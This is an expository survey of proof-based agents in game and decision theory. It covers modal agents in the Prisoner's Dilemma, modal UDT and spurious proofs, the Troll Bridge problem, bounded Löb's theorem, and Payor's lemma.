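TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot but not with any unexploitable program, because that program would have to cooperate with DefectBot, which always defects. TrollBot also doesn't cooperate with itself. It cooperates with DefectBot exactly if □⊥, so it cooperates with its own copy exactly if □□⊥, which is false.

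This is an extreme case of a general problem. Suppose a modal agent X cooperates with a modal agent W, and another modal agent Y defects against W. Some theory PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. Define Z to cooperate with an opponent if and only if PA+n proves that the opponent cooperates with W. Then Z cooperates with X and defects against Y. If instead X defects against W and Y cooperates, Z can search for a proof of defection and still treat X and Y the same way. Some third agent can therefore reward or punish any difference in behaviour, and the agent it rewards need not be the more sensible of the two.

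JustBot shows that a ranking based only on matches between modal agents can miss a serious weakness. It cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. This is also FairBot's rule, so the two programs act alike against every opponent. No modal agent can treat them differently, so none can exploit JustBot.

But a program outside this class can exploit JustBot. For example, a program could compare texts and cooperate only with FairBot's exact source code. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. But JustBot's source code is different from FairBot's, so the program defects and gets 3 points. FairBot can't be exploited this way, because it looks for a proof about its own match.

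WaitFairBot has a version for each number K. WaitFairBot_K cooperates if and only if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates and PA+K is consistent. For K = 0, this is FairBot's rule with the extra condition that PA is consistent. The condition always holds, because PA is consistent, but PA can't prove it. PA therefore can't prove that WaitFairBot₀ cooperates with anyone, and as a result WaitFairBot₀ defects against FairBot and even against its own copies. To an opponent that searches for proofs, what PA can prove about a program matters as well as what the program does.

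WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot and with a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1). But if a modal agent defects against DefectBot, it won't achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. Barasz and colleagues omitted their proof of this because it had grown too long, but the chain gives a short one.

PA+K is inconsistent at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at those worlds, as DefectBot does. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot from world h upward, and choose K to be at least h. X's action at world K depends only on its opponent's actions at lower worlds, where WaitFairBot_K and DefectBot act identically, so X defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K. The axioms of PA+K are true at world K, so from world K+1 upward it is false that PA+K proves that X cooperates. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects against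 X at those worlds too, and hence at every world.

So each modal agent can check the chain only up to a certain level, and for some opponents, the evidence that they would cooperate appears only above that level.

These results don't rule out a useful standard of optimality. Barasz and colleagues suggested that PrudentBot may be good enough against the agents one would expect to meet, since nobody has much reason to build a TrollBot or a JustBot, but they could not make this precise. A commenter on Arbital's page later doubted that any deep notion of optimality exists here, and valued these matches mainly as illustrations of a few basic ideas in decision theory.

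### What two rational agents would do

Barasz and colleagues say these results do not yet show that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the code each one reads is guaranteed to be the code that runs. Without this guarantee, a player could show the opponent FairBot's code and run DefectBot. The proof search is also unbounded, and the authors warn that even a bounded version might take far too long to run. They see only the slightest resemblance between their programs and people reading each other's intentions. Governments and companies may be a closer match, but they don't think the results apply straightforwardly to those either. They claim to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, but they don't claim that it is practical.

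LaVictoire and colleagues add that more realistic agents would probably hold probabilistic beliefs, including beliefs about the other agent's algorithm, and would combine proof with other kinds of inference. They expect their results to carry over to such agents only to the extent that deduction remains important.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unusually easy to cooperate in, because it has an obvious outcome to cooperate on. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that if one player submits FairBot and the other submits PrudentBot, their choices form a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that the players can't both gain even by switching programs together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, and both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

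Other games have several outcomes worth agreeing on, and the players may prefer different ones. Suppose that Row and Column must each choose left or right. If both choose left, Row gets 3 points and Column gets 2. If both choose right, Row gets 2 and Column gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Each player submits a program that chooses the other player's favourite if PA proves that the other program chooses it, and otherwise chooses its own player's favourite. Row's program therefore chooses right only if PA proves that Column's program does. Column's program chooses right only if PA doesn't prove that Row's program chooses left, and if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it doesn't prove this. The same holds with the roles reversed, so Row's program chooses left, Column's chooses right, and neither player gets anything.

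A different pair of programs would agree, but the players would first have to settle which outcome the programs should favour. This bargaining problem gets harder with more players. Barasz and colleagues list it as open, and find it easier to imagine two programs cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma than three programs agreeing on how to divide a prize they all lose if no majority forms.

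## Agents that prove what their own actions lead to, from 2010

FairBot searches for a proof of one fixed sentence and doesn't compare the outcomes of its two actions. A program needs that comparison to choose well in an unfamiliar problem. But a deterministic program's source code makes every action except one logically impossible, so it isn't obvious what "if I took the other action" could mean. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein call such conditionals counterpossibles in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), and discuss proof search as one way to make sense of them.

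### Choosing by proof

Vladimir Slepnev described a program of this kind in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The environment is a program that calls the agent and returns a payoff, and the agent is a program that can read the source code of both. Write A for the action the agent takes and U for the payoff. The agent does the following:

1. Go through all proofs up to a fixed length, and note every theorem of the form "A = a → U = u".
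2. Find the theorem with the highest u, and take its action a.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box holds $1000, and the player may take the closed box alone or both boxes. In Slepnev's version the predictor simply runs the agent's program, so the environment calls the agent twice, once to fill the box and once to see what the agent takes. Two theorems then follow from the environment's code, whatever the agent's code looks like:

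- A = one → U = 1,000,000
- A = both → U = 1000

The agent takes one box and gets the million.

It is puzzling that this works. The agent doesn't take both boxes, so "A = both" is false, and a false premise implies anything. Both "A = both → U = 0" and "A = both → U = 5,000,000" are therefore true. If the agent found a proof of the second, it would take both boxes and get $1000, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If it found a proof of the first, that proof and the theorem that taking both boxes yields $1000 would together prove that the agent doesn't take both. One more short step would prove "A = both → U = 5,000,000". If the length limit leaves room for that step, the agent would find this proof too and take both boxes, and PA would again have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound and the limit leaves that room, the agent finds neither proof.

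The agent can't follow this reasoning itself, because PA doesn't prove its own consistency. If the agent could, it would be able to deduce its own choice in advance, which would lead to the problem described next.

### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the agent may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and gets what it takes. This agent looks for a proof of any sentence of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)", stops at the first one it finds, and takes the bill with the higher payoff. Let P be the sentence

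(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0).

Assume for now that if P has a proof, the agent comes to it before any proof that would make it take the 10. Then:

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5, since 5 is more than 0.
3. So A = 5 and U = 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is true because its premise, A = 10, is false.
4. So P is true. PA can carry out lines 1 to 3, so it proves □P → P.
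5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent finds this proof and takes the 5. PA has still proved only true sentences. The sentence "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent doesn't take the 10, and the agent doesn't take it because it has proved this sentence. Researchers call such proofs spurious.

The argument depends on the assumed search order. PA also proves (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 10), directly from the environment's code. If the agent finds that proof first, it takes the 10. PA can then prove by calculation that A = 10 and U = 10, so it refutes P. Line 2 therefore requires that the agent find a proof of P first, and line 4 requires that PA can prove that it does.

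cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, guaranteed this by giving the search to a separate program. (The username is Slepnev's, and he credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem.) The separate program looks for a proof of one sentence only, that taking the 5 pays 5 and that doing anything else pays at most 5. The agent accepts any valid proof that some action is best. The searcher never passes on an honest proof because it isn't looking for one, so the argument goes through and the agent gets 5.

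An agent could also find a spurious proof by accident. Suppose the environment performs a long calculation before it returns the 10. A genuine proof has to work through that calculation, while a spurious one can skip it by showing that the agent never gets that far. An agent that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might then stop at the spurious one. cousin_it left open whether someone could build an environment that reliably misleads an agent that searches proofs strictly in order of length. One reader tried, but had difficulty ruling out that the agent would find some other proof first.

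The 2010 algorithm is safer because it keeps searching and chooses the action with the highest payoff it has proved. But this protects it only if the proofs of the actions' real payoffs fit within the length limit, and the algorithm doesn't specify how large that limit must be for a given environment.

### Taking any action one proves one won't take

Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov removed the limit in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Their agent consults an oracle for provability, as FairBot does, and has one additional rule:

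1. If PA proves A ≠ a for some action a, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is called the "chicken rule", from the phrase "play chicken with the universe". If PA proved A ≠ a, the agent would take action a, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent never uses the rule.

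This removes the spurious proof about the ten-dollar bill. Suppose PA proves A = 10 → U = 0. It also proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the environment's code, so it proves A ≠ 10. By the chicken rule the agent then takes the 10, and PA has proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it proves only the correct payoff for each bill, and the agent takes the 10. The same argument covers Newcomb's problem and any other environment in which PA proves the correct payoff of every action. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent fails at step 2.

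Consistency alone isn't enough here. The original post said that a spurious proof would make the theory inconsistent, which was changed to "unsound" after a reader's correction. For example, suppose the agent searches for proofs in the consistent but unsound theory PA + □⊥, and checks the 5 first. This theory proves its own inconsistency, so it also proves that it proves A ≠ 5. From the chicken rule, it then proves that the agent takes the 5, and hence that A ≠ 10. When the agent runs, it finds no proof of A ≠ 5 but finds the proof of A ≠ 10, so it takes the 10, and it would take the second action on its list whatever the payoffs were.

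Under this rule, the agent can't prove in PA which action it will take, because a proof that it takes the 5 would also give a proof that it doesn't take the 10. The rule also keeps each available action consistent with PA, so the agent can reason about taking any of them without reaching a contradiction.

### The same agent in provability logic

Slepnev later restated the agent in the language of GL. This version is known as modal UDT, and Fallenstein worked out much of its theory in 2015. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything. The problems here involve no observations, so being updateless makes no difference.

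The outcomes are numbered from 1 (the best) to n (the worst), and the actions from 1 to m. A decision problem is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), one for each outcome. Here a stands for the variables a₁, …, aₘ, and aᵢ means that the agent takes action i. GL must prove that exactly one formula in the list is true. The environment can run the agent, so the variables aᵢ may occur outside boxes.

A decision procedure is a similar list T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), with one formula for each action and variables for the outcomes. Every variable must be inside a box, because the agent can't run an environment that contains the agent itself and can only search for proofs about that environment. A procedure and a problem together therefore have exactly one solution, by the fixed point theorem.

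Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i, and Uⱼ means that outcome j occurs, with outcomes numbered from best to worst. Modal UDT checks whether PA proves A₁ → U₁, then A₂ → U₁, and so on through the actions. It then does the same for U₂ and each later outcome in turn. It takes the action in the first implication that PA proves, or action 1 if PA proves none.

In the choice between bills, suppose that taking the $10 bill is action 1, and let p be "the agent takes the $10 bill". The agent gets $10 if and only if it takes that bill, so p ↔ □(p → p). Since p → p is a tautology, PA proves □(p → p), and so proves that the agent takes the $10 bill. *From halting oracles to modal logic* uses an example of this form to show how to translate a proof-searching program into a modal formula.

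If the 5 is action 1, the agent first checks whether taking the 5 provably yields $10. It never does, so the implication amounts to "the agent doesn't take the 5". With q for "the agent takes the 5", the equation is

q ↔ □¬q,

which is the equation for "This sentence is refutable". Its fixed point is □⊥, and □⊥ is false, so the agent moves on to the next check and takes the 10.

Modal UDT has no separate chicken rule because its search order has the same effect. A proof that the agent won't take an action also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, since a false premise implies anything. The agent looks for proofs about the best outcome first, so it would act on such a proof.

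### When it does as well as possible

Modal UDT has an optimality theorem for problems that are fair in the sense that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes. Formally, a problem is provably extensional if

GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)),

where a and b are lists of variables and ↔ between lists means that each entry is equivalent to its counterpart. Newcomb's problem meets the condition when the predictor runs the agent. So does any problem in which the action variables never occur inside boxes.

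In such a problem each action has one outcome, though PA may be unable to prove which. Fallenstein's first version of the theorem therefore added the true list of actions and outcomes to PA as an extra axiom. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* records a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. The list is a formula without variables, and for every true formula of this kind there is a theory in the tower PA+n that proves it. So the theorem can be put this way:

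In every provably extensional problem, modal UDT gets the best available outcome if it searches for proofs in PA+n, where n is any number above a threshold that depends on the problem.

The proof has two parts. First, for large enough N, PA+N proves the true list. If action i leads to the best available outcome j, then PA+n proves Aᵢ → Uⱼ, so the search stops there if it hasn't stopped already. Second, wherever the search stops, PA+n has proved that the agent's action leads to a particular outcome. Since PA+n is sound and the agent takes that action, the agent gets that outcome. The outcome can't be worse than j, because the search goes from best to worst, and it can't be better, because no action achieves anything better than j.

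Relatedly, modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision procedure on a provably extensional problem if it searches for proofs in a sound theory that proves what action the other procedure takes on that problem and what outcome it gets.

### A problem designed to defeat it

N depends on the problem, and no single N works for all of them. The LessWrong user drnickbone had described a general way to defeat any given decision theory with a fair problem, and Fallenstein put it into modal form. The environment works out what modal UDT with PA would do in this same problem. It pays $10 to an agent that does something else and $5 to an agent that does the same.

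The outcome depends only on the action, so the problem is provably extensional. But modal UDT with PA always does what it does, so it gets $5. With two actions, we can calculate its choice on the chain of worlds:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action of modal UDT with PA | first | second | first |

Modal UDT with PA therefore takes the first action, and a program that always takes the second one gets $10. PA+2 proves that modal UDT with PA takes the first action, but PA and PA+1 don't. Modal UDT with PA+2 therefore takes the second action and gets $10, as the theorem guarantees for a strong enough theory. An environment that imitates modal UDT with PA+2 would defeat that version too.

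This is hard to count against modal UDT in particular, because the same construction works against every modal decision procedure. The environment rewards agents that can answer a question designed to be slightly too hard for one chosen agent.

Problems that aren't extensional cause more serious trouble. Return to Newcomb's problem, but let the predictor fill the closed box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes only that box. The payoff now depends on what PA can prove about the agent as well as on what the agent does. For modal UDT with PA, with taking one box as the first action, the chain gives:

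| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes | one | both | both | one | one |
| Closed box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |

At world 3, the agent takes only the closed box because that box was full at every lower world where it did so. But the box is empty at world 3, so from world 4 upward the agent has no proof about either action and falls back on the first action in its list, which is to take only the closed box. The box is empty, so the agent gets nothing. Reversing the list changes the steps but not the result. A program that always takes only the closed box, without reasoning, gets $1,000,000.

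One way to try to help the agent is to give it a stronger theory for each successive search. *pa 100 cannot always predict modal udt* calls this escalating modal UDT and reports that a program with a constant action can still outperform it in environments that predict the agent by proof.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) raises a different objection, that the agent can reason badly even with its repair against spurious proofs. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who presented a more abstract version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Eisenstat was arguing against Scott Garrabrant's idea of comparing proof lengths to determine what would happen after an action.

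An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, and being blown up is worth −10. The agent looks for proofs about its actions, starting with the highest payoff, and checks crossing before staying. If it finds no proof, it stays.

Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can argue as follows:

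1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0. Either of these, together with B, gives crossing two different payoffs, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10", because the premise is refutable. PA can verify that it proves this, and that an agent with such a proof crosses. So PA proves that the agent crosses, and it is inconsistent.
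5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that if PA proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

PA also proves that staying yields 0, so the agent stays.

The order of the two assumptions matters. Demski first presented the argument by assuming that the agent crosses and then applying Löb's theorem under that assumption. One reader objected that this isn't valid in general, for the same reason that the attempt to combine Löb's theorem with the deduction theorem fails. If we instead start by assuming that PA proves B, we have discharged the assumption about crossing by line 6, and PA proves □B → B without assuming that the agent crosses.

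The chain confirms the result. The agent crosses only at world 0, so "the agent crosses" is equivalent to □⊥. PA therefore proves that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent, which is exactly when the troll blows up the bridge.

The chicken rule doesn't help with the bridge because it relies on a conflict between a proof that an action is bad and a proof of the action's real value. In the choice between bills, PA proves that taking the 10 yields $10. If PA also proved that taking it yields nothing, it would follow that the agent doesn't take the 10, and the rule would then make the agent take it. PA has no conflicting proof that the bridge is safe, because that would require PA to prove its own consistency.

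The optimality theorem applies, since the payoff depends only on whether the agent crosses. If the agent searches in PA+1, it can prove that PA is consistent, so it crosses and gets 10. To stop this agent, the troll has to check the consistency of PA+1 instead. The problem arises when the bridge's safety depends on the consistency of the agent's own theory.

### Is the agent wrong to stay?

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it seems that the agent ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge. Demski doesn't object to the decision to stay, which makes sense for an agent that acts only on proofs and can't prove that this bridge is safe.

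One reader replied that the reasoning is sane when rephrased. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved that I am consistent. But then I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up, so I had better not cross. Demski answered that a chess player shouldn't reject a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate on the grounds that only bad players sacrifice their queens and a bad player would bungle the mate. After some discussion, Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to expect further mistakes after a move that looks foolish. That reasoning is circular only if the move looks foolish solely because of those expected mistakes.

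The reader seems to be right about the agent that acts on proofs. This agent would cross only if its theory were inconsistent, and PA proves this from the agent's source code. The sentence "if it crosses, the bridge blows up" correctly describes the agent. Another reader pointed out that someone watching the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but this doesn't mean the agent should use the same conditional when deciding what to do.

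Demski's stronger case is an agent that acts on probabilities and could take a calculated risk. It assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and takes the action with the higher expected payoff, or stays if the expected payoffs are equal. Expectations conditional on an event of probability 0 are undefined, so the agent needs a version of the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule.

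Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Then crossing has the lower expected payoff, so if the agent crosses anyway, it must be following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it stays. This looks like a mistake, because the sizes of the payoffs make no difference. If the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10, the agent would stay, no matter how unlikely it thought the explosion was before finding the proof.

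Demski compares this problem to a standard objection to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. In the usual example, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. The theory seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Similarly, this agent avoids the bridge because crossing would be evidence that its reasoning was faulty.

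Experience may not correct the mistake. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that an agent that uses logical induction and occasionally explores at random could cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and stop. In that version the troll also punishes crossings the agent makes while exploring. A typical reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards and doesn't look for proofs, can keep crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to be good.

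### Changing the agent or its conditionals

An early reply to *Troll Bridge* pointed out that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no proof. If it crosses by default, it can cross without having proved anything, and line 3 fails. Demski responded by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent reaches its default. The troll's behavior then no longer depends only on consistency, which makes the problem look more artificial, but it isn't reassuring either if the agent's good sense depends on an arbitrary default.

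Another reader suggested that the agent could notice that this line of thought was harmful and stop, or return to its earlier beliefs. Demski objected that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop thinking before its beliefs were reliable enough to judge which thoughts to avoid. An agent that erased what it had learned would also need a way to avoid relearning it.

Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to exclude, and these are much more common than trolls. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski instead gives up the assumption that an agent's conditional expectations must follow what it can prove. On this view, conditional expectations are partly subjective, like probabilities, and rationality only partly constrains them. The agent may then expect a good result from crossing even if it has a proof that crossing leads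 to −10. A proof of B no longer guarantees that the agent will stay, so the derivation of □B → B fails and Löb's theorem can't be applied.

In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Demski added that these expectations should come from experience, and that when the agent takes an action, the result should match what it expected. A critic worried about an agent that relies on an expectation it can prove wrong. Demski accepted that the expectations could in principle conflict with proof, but replied that this agent would never see such a proof, because the proof exists only for agents that would obey it. That answers the worry about this bridge, but gives less guidance to an agent facing a kind of bridge it has never crossed, because it has no experience to rely on and proof is no longer binding.

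## Cooperation with a limited proof search, 2016 to 2025

The FairBot of 2014 relies on an oracle, so a version that a computer can run needs a proof budget k instead. This version goes through every string of at most k symbols, cooperates if one of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Write FBₖ for this program and p(k) for "FBₖ cooperates with its own copy". From the source code, PA proves

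p(k) ↔ □ₖp(k).

Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this equivalence. The theorem requires PA to prove □p(k) → p(k), where the proof of p(k) may have any length, and the source code gives only □ₖp(k) → p(k). Mutual defection is also possible. If no string of k symbols or fewer proves p(k), both programs defect and p(k) is false, and PA can prove this by a check of all the strings. This happens when k is 10, because no proof about a program fits into ten symbols.

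For large k, the programs find a proof and cooperate, even though each needs a proof of at most k symbols about a search through all strings of that length, and a record of the search would be far longer than k symbols. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion, around 95% of them expected the search to run out and the programs to defect.

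### Löb's theorem with lengths

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof length. It applies to PA with numbers written in binary, so that writing k takes about log k symbols instead of k. Proofs may also introduce abbreviations. Let p(k) now be any formula about a number k, and let f(k) be a computable budget. The theorem states:

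If ⊢ "for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that ⊢ "for all k > k̂, p(k)".

The budget f(k) must grow faster than e(c log k) for every constant c, where e(n) is the number of symbols PA needs to verify a proof of n symbols. Critch expects e(n) to be proportional to n in a well-designed proof system, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than log k. Critch and his co-authors use this special case of the 2019 journal version in their 2022 paper.

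Some condition of this kind is necessary because a proof of p(k) has to contain the number k. If f(k) were half the length of k in binary, every proof of p(k) would be longer than f(k), and PA could prove this. The premise would then hold trivially for any formula about k, even a false one such as "k is not equal to k".

The proof follows Löb's line by line. It uses two intermediate budgets, g and h, where g outgrows log k, h outgrows e(g), and f outgrows h. In the table, p, ψ, f, g and h all depend on k, and L is any length that grows no faster than log k.

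| Line | Löb's proof | With budgets | Reason in the bounded proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | □_f p → p | premise |
| 2 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → P) | ψ ↔ (□_g ψ → p) | diagonal lemma, for all k at once |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → P)) | □_L (ψ → (□_g ψ → p)) | line 2 has a fixed proof, and applying it to k adds about log k symbols |
| 4 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □P) | □_g ψ → (□_h □_g ψ → □_(g+h+L) p) | joining proofs adds their lengths |
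| 5 | □ψ → □□ψ | □_g ψ → □_h □_g ψ | verifying a proof of length g takes e(g) symbols, which is less than h |
| 6 | □ψ → □P | □_g ψ → □_f p | lines 4 and 5, since g + h + L is less than f |
| 7 | □ψ → P | □_g ψ → p | lines 6 and 1 |
| 8 | ψ | ψ | lines 7 and 2 |
| 9 | □ψ | □_g ψ | line 8 has a fixed proof, and applying it to k takes L symbols, which is less than g |
| 10 | P | p | lines 7 and 9 |

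Lines 5, 6 and 9 hold only when k is large, which is where k̂ comes from. The proof avoids the apparent regress because line 8 is a single proof about all large k. Applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. The proof derives only what would follow if the search succeeded, without writing out the search itself.

### Two FairBots with budget k

For FairBot, p(k) is "FBₖ cooperates with its own copy" and f(k) is k. The premise □ₖp(k) → p(k) follows from the source code, and k grows faster than log k. So there is a k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k > k̂. This general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds about log k symbols, so for large enough k the proof of p(k) fits into k symbols. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

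Another problem arises when one program has budget m and its opponent has budget n, where n has more than m digits. A proof within the first program's budget is then too short even to contain the number n. Critch therefore lets a program's budget increase with the length of its opponent's code. A program with parameter k is G-fair if PA proves that it cooperates whenever some proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that its opponent, whose code has length ℓ, cooperates with it.

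Critch's second theorem is that any two G-fair programs cooperate if both their parameters are above some threshold and G grows fast enough. If e(n) is proportional to n, then G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² grows fast enough. The two programs can have different authors and use different programming languages.

### Could the threshold be a nonstandard number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, doubted that the theorem applies to programs we can run. The theorem guarantees cooperation only for proof-search budgets above a threshold, k̂. PA can't rule out nonstandard numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones, and Stevens argued that k̂ might be one of them. If so, real FairBots might never cooperate, because their budgets are ordinary numbers.

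The objection depends on where "there is a number k̂" stands. If it stood inside PA, the theorem would give

⊢ "there is a k̂ such that p(k) for all k > k̂".

PA might then be unable to prove of any particular number that it is large enough. But if PA is sound, this sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, so an ordinary threshold would exist.

In Critch's theorem, the quantifier over k̂ is outside PA. We choose k̂, and PA then proves a sentence that contains k̂ written in binary. A proof is a finite string, so k̂ is an ordinary number. FBₖ checks finitely many strings rather than working inside a nonstandard structure, and such a check has the same result in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Stevens's objection therefore fails, although he is right that the theorem doesn't give the size of k̂.

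Nonstandard numbers do cause trouble elsewhere in the proof. Critch uses the fact that g + h + L is less than f for all large k inside PA. This requires PA to prove the inequality, but the theorem only assumes that it is true. For example, suppose a program sets its budget f(k) to k, unless some number up to k encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1, in which case it sets the budget to 0. If PA is consistent, f(k) is always k, so it grows fast enough. But PA can prove that if PA is inconsistent, the budget is eventually 0 and the program defects. So if PA proved that the program cooperates with its copy for all large k, PA would also prove its own consistency.

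The theorem therefore needs the stronger condition that PA can prove f grows fast enough. The result for FairBot still holds, because its budget is k and PA can prove the inequalities.

### How large is large enough?

Levine posed an open problem in September 2026, the first part of which concerns Löb's original theorem. If PA proves □P → P in n symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of P require? Levine notes that with a polynomial bound and explicit constants, the argument for cooperation would give a sufficient limit for the proof search, instead of only showing that one exists.

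The table suggests that the answer is polynomial if e(n) is. The most demanding step is line 9, where PA has to verify its proof of ψ, which contains the given proof of □P → P. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that e(n) is at most polynomial for their version of PA, and checked the proof by machine. Their bound is weaker than the linear bound Critch expected, but it is enough for the bounded theorem because a polynomial in log k still grows more slowly than k. They also checked that two FairBots cooperate for all large k, but did not compute the threshold.

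The second part of Levine's problem asks for this threshold in a specific proof system. Levine says to first establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, and then use "the repaired cooperation argument". "Internal domination" is probably the condition that PA itself proves that f outgrows the other budgets. Critch's argument for G-fair programs uses similar inequalities, and it also treats a rule about what PA proves as if it were an implication inside PA. Levine doesn't explain in the problem statement what needed repair, but judging from Critch's proof, a repaired argument would presumably correct both steps.

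The threshold need not be enormous. Suppose, for illustration, that e(n) is 10n and that L is never more than 1000 log₂ k. With g = k/100 and h = k/5, all the inequalities hold once k is a little over two million. These constants are not estimates, and the problem is to compute the real ones. Levine also suggests tabulating the smallest k that produces cooperation for two specific programs in a weak proof system. The table could show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

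### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a much shorter argument for programs with a slightly different rule. It appears in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, and the lemma is:

If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.

The proof takes six lines:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), because this is a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
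5. ⊢ □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 5 and 3.

The proof does not use D3, the principle that □P implies □□P, or need the sentence ψ from Löb's proof. The self-reference in the applications comes from x itself, which describes programs that reason about x.

The post applies the lemma to three programs. Let A, B and C say that the first, second and third program cooperates, and let x be A ∧ B ∧ C. Each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, "if there is a proof that we all cooperate, then we all will". The programs may use different theories, as long as each theory contains PA. In that case, □x means that all three theories prove x, and this box still satisfies D1 and D2. If all three programs can prove □x → x, they all cooperate, so

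⊢ □(□x → x) → x.

By the lemma, PA proves x, and all three programs cooperate.

According to the post, this proof takes about 6 lines, a third of the 18 needed if one proves Löb's theorem first. The ratio depends on how one counts lines, since the table above proves Löb's theorem in ten. Avoiding D3 may matter more, because D3 has a long proof in arithmetic and, in the bounded theorem, is the step that requires PA to verify proofs about proofs.

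One reader noticed that a program with this rule also cooperates if it proves ¬□x, meaning that there is no proof that everyone cooperates. The implication □x → x then follows trivially. This never happens with an unlimited proof search, because PA, if consistent, can't prove of any sentence that it is unprovable.

A reply to the post shows that the two-player version is unexploitable. Let A ↔ □(□A → B), where A means that the program cooperates and B means that its opponent does. A is equivalent to a boxed sentence, so by D3 it implies □A, and hence □□A. By D2, A also implies □□A → □B. So A implies □B, which means that the program cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does. This proof uses D3, which isn't needed to prove that two such programs cooperate.

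With a proof budget, PA can prove ¬□ₖx by checking all the strings, so safety requires this proof to be longer than the budget allows. Another reply proposes a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols about its opponent. If the proof has i symbols, it must show that the opponent will cooperate if the program's own cooperation has a proof of at most i + c symbols, where c is a constant. The reply states without proof that two such programs cooperate when their budgets are large enough. The extra c symbols must be enough to verify the proof the program has found. The number needed seems to grow with i, so a constant may not be enough.

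### Can we prove Löb's theorem without the extra sentence?

Critch and his co-authors had asked whether one can prove Löb's theorem itself without ψ. They conjectured that a proof could refer to itself instead, along these lines:

1. This proof is a proof of P.
2. Therefore □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P.
4. Therefore P.

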